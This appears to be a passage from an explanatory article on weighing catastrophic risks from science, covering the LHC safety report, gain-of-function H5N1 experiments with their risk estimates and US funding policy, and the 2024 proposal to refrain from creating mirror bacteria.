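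They applied the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious error. The chance of disaster if the report was wrong would still have to be below 0.15%. They concluded that the report shouldn't be the final word, but praised it for combining separate arguments, because a second independent argument makes a mistake in the first less harmful. The report argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that dense stars would already have been destroyed if stable, uncharged black holes were dangerous.

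CERN started the collider in 2008 without the further review that some had called for. If the risk was really one in a million and ten more years would have removed it, then by the break-even formula the early start had to make the world better by about four parts in a million at a 3% discount rate, or a hundred parts in a million at 0.1% (own arithmetic). These improvements are a thousand times those required at a risk of one in a billion, and it is much less obvious that getting particle physics results ten years earlier could achieve them.

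### Experiments that make viruses more contagious

The danger from virus research is less speculative, because laboratory workers sometimes catch the diseases they study. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic, and which mutations to watch for.

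In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory-year of this work carried a risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. They based this on the rate of accidental infections in high-containment laboratories in the United States, about two per thousand laboratory-years, and on the chance that an infected worker starts an outbreak nobody can contain. Such a pandemic might kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. On these figures, each year of work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.6 million expected deaths. Even the worst case would leave most people alive, which makes it milder than the disaster feared at Brookhaven, but its estimated probability is far higher.

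Fouchier replied that these averages didn't describe his laboratory, which had extra barriers and trained, vaccinated staff. By his calculation, the work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. His objection to using average infection rates is reasonable, but his figure illustrates the problem that Ord and colleagues describe. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is wrong and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is right, the yearly risk is about 1 in 10 million. That is over 3,000 times his figure, though the expected deaths are still only about two a year. If the chance that he is wrong is 1 in 10, the expected deaths rise to about 200 a year (own arithmetic).

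Critics of the experiments also argue that safer methods can provide the same public health benefits. Researchers can study single viral proteins, compare the genes of human and animal strains, or work on vaccines that protect against many kinds of flu. Supporters answer that only experiments with whole viruses in living animals can show which combinations of mutations let a virus spread, and that this knowledge helps health agencies decide which wild strains to prepare for.

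The extra benefit of the dangerous experiments is therefore whatever they reveal that safer work would miss or find only later. Suppose a natural flu pandemic that kills 20 million people has a 2% chance of happening each year, which means 400,000 expected deaths a year. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, a laboratory-year would have to reduce that toll by 0.5% more than safer methods could to offset its own risk (own arithmetic). A single discovery might achieve that if it led to a better vaccine, but a longer list of worrying mutations probably wouldn't.

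In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended that pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects. Broader rules were due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered officials to replace them within 120 days. His executive order also suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the replacement rules were complete, and ended funding for such work in countries including China and Iran. None of these measures set a numerical limit on the acceptable risk of a pandemic.

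### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* proposed giving up the creation of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. Chemists could already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA, but a whole mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away.

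The scientists feared that such a bacterium could infect people, animals and plants largely undetected by their immune systems. The viruses and many of the microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, so it could spread through the environment. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, or fund attempts to, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. People who want to go ahead would therefore have to make the case for safety first, whereas at Brookhaven critics had to find a flaw in it.

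Restraint also gives up much less in this case. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, and the proposal would not restrict that research. The main loss would be a possible cheaper way to manufacture the molecules, and no patients are waiting for a treatment that only a mirror bacterium could provide. Even a small risk of a global disaster would outweigh the small benefit of getting the technology sooner.

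Some of the 38 scientists had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the proposal, and much of the later disagreement has been about which steps leading up to a mirror cell to restrict. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. It could make long mirror proteins far more cheaply for medical research, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror bacterium.
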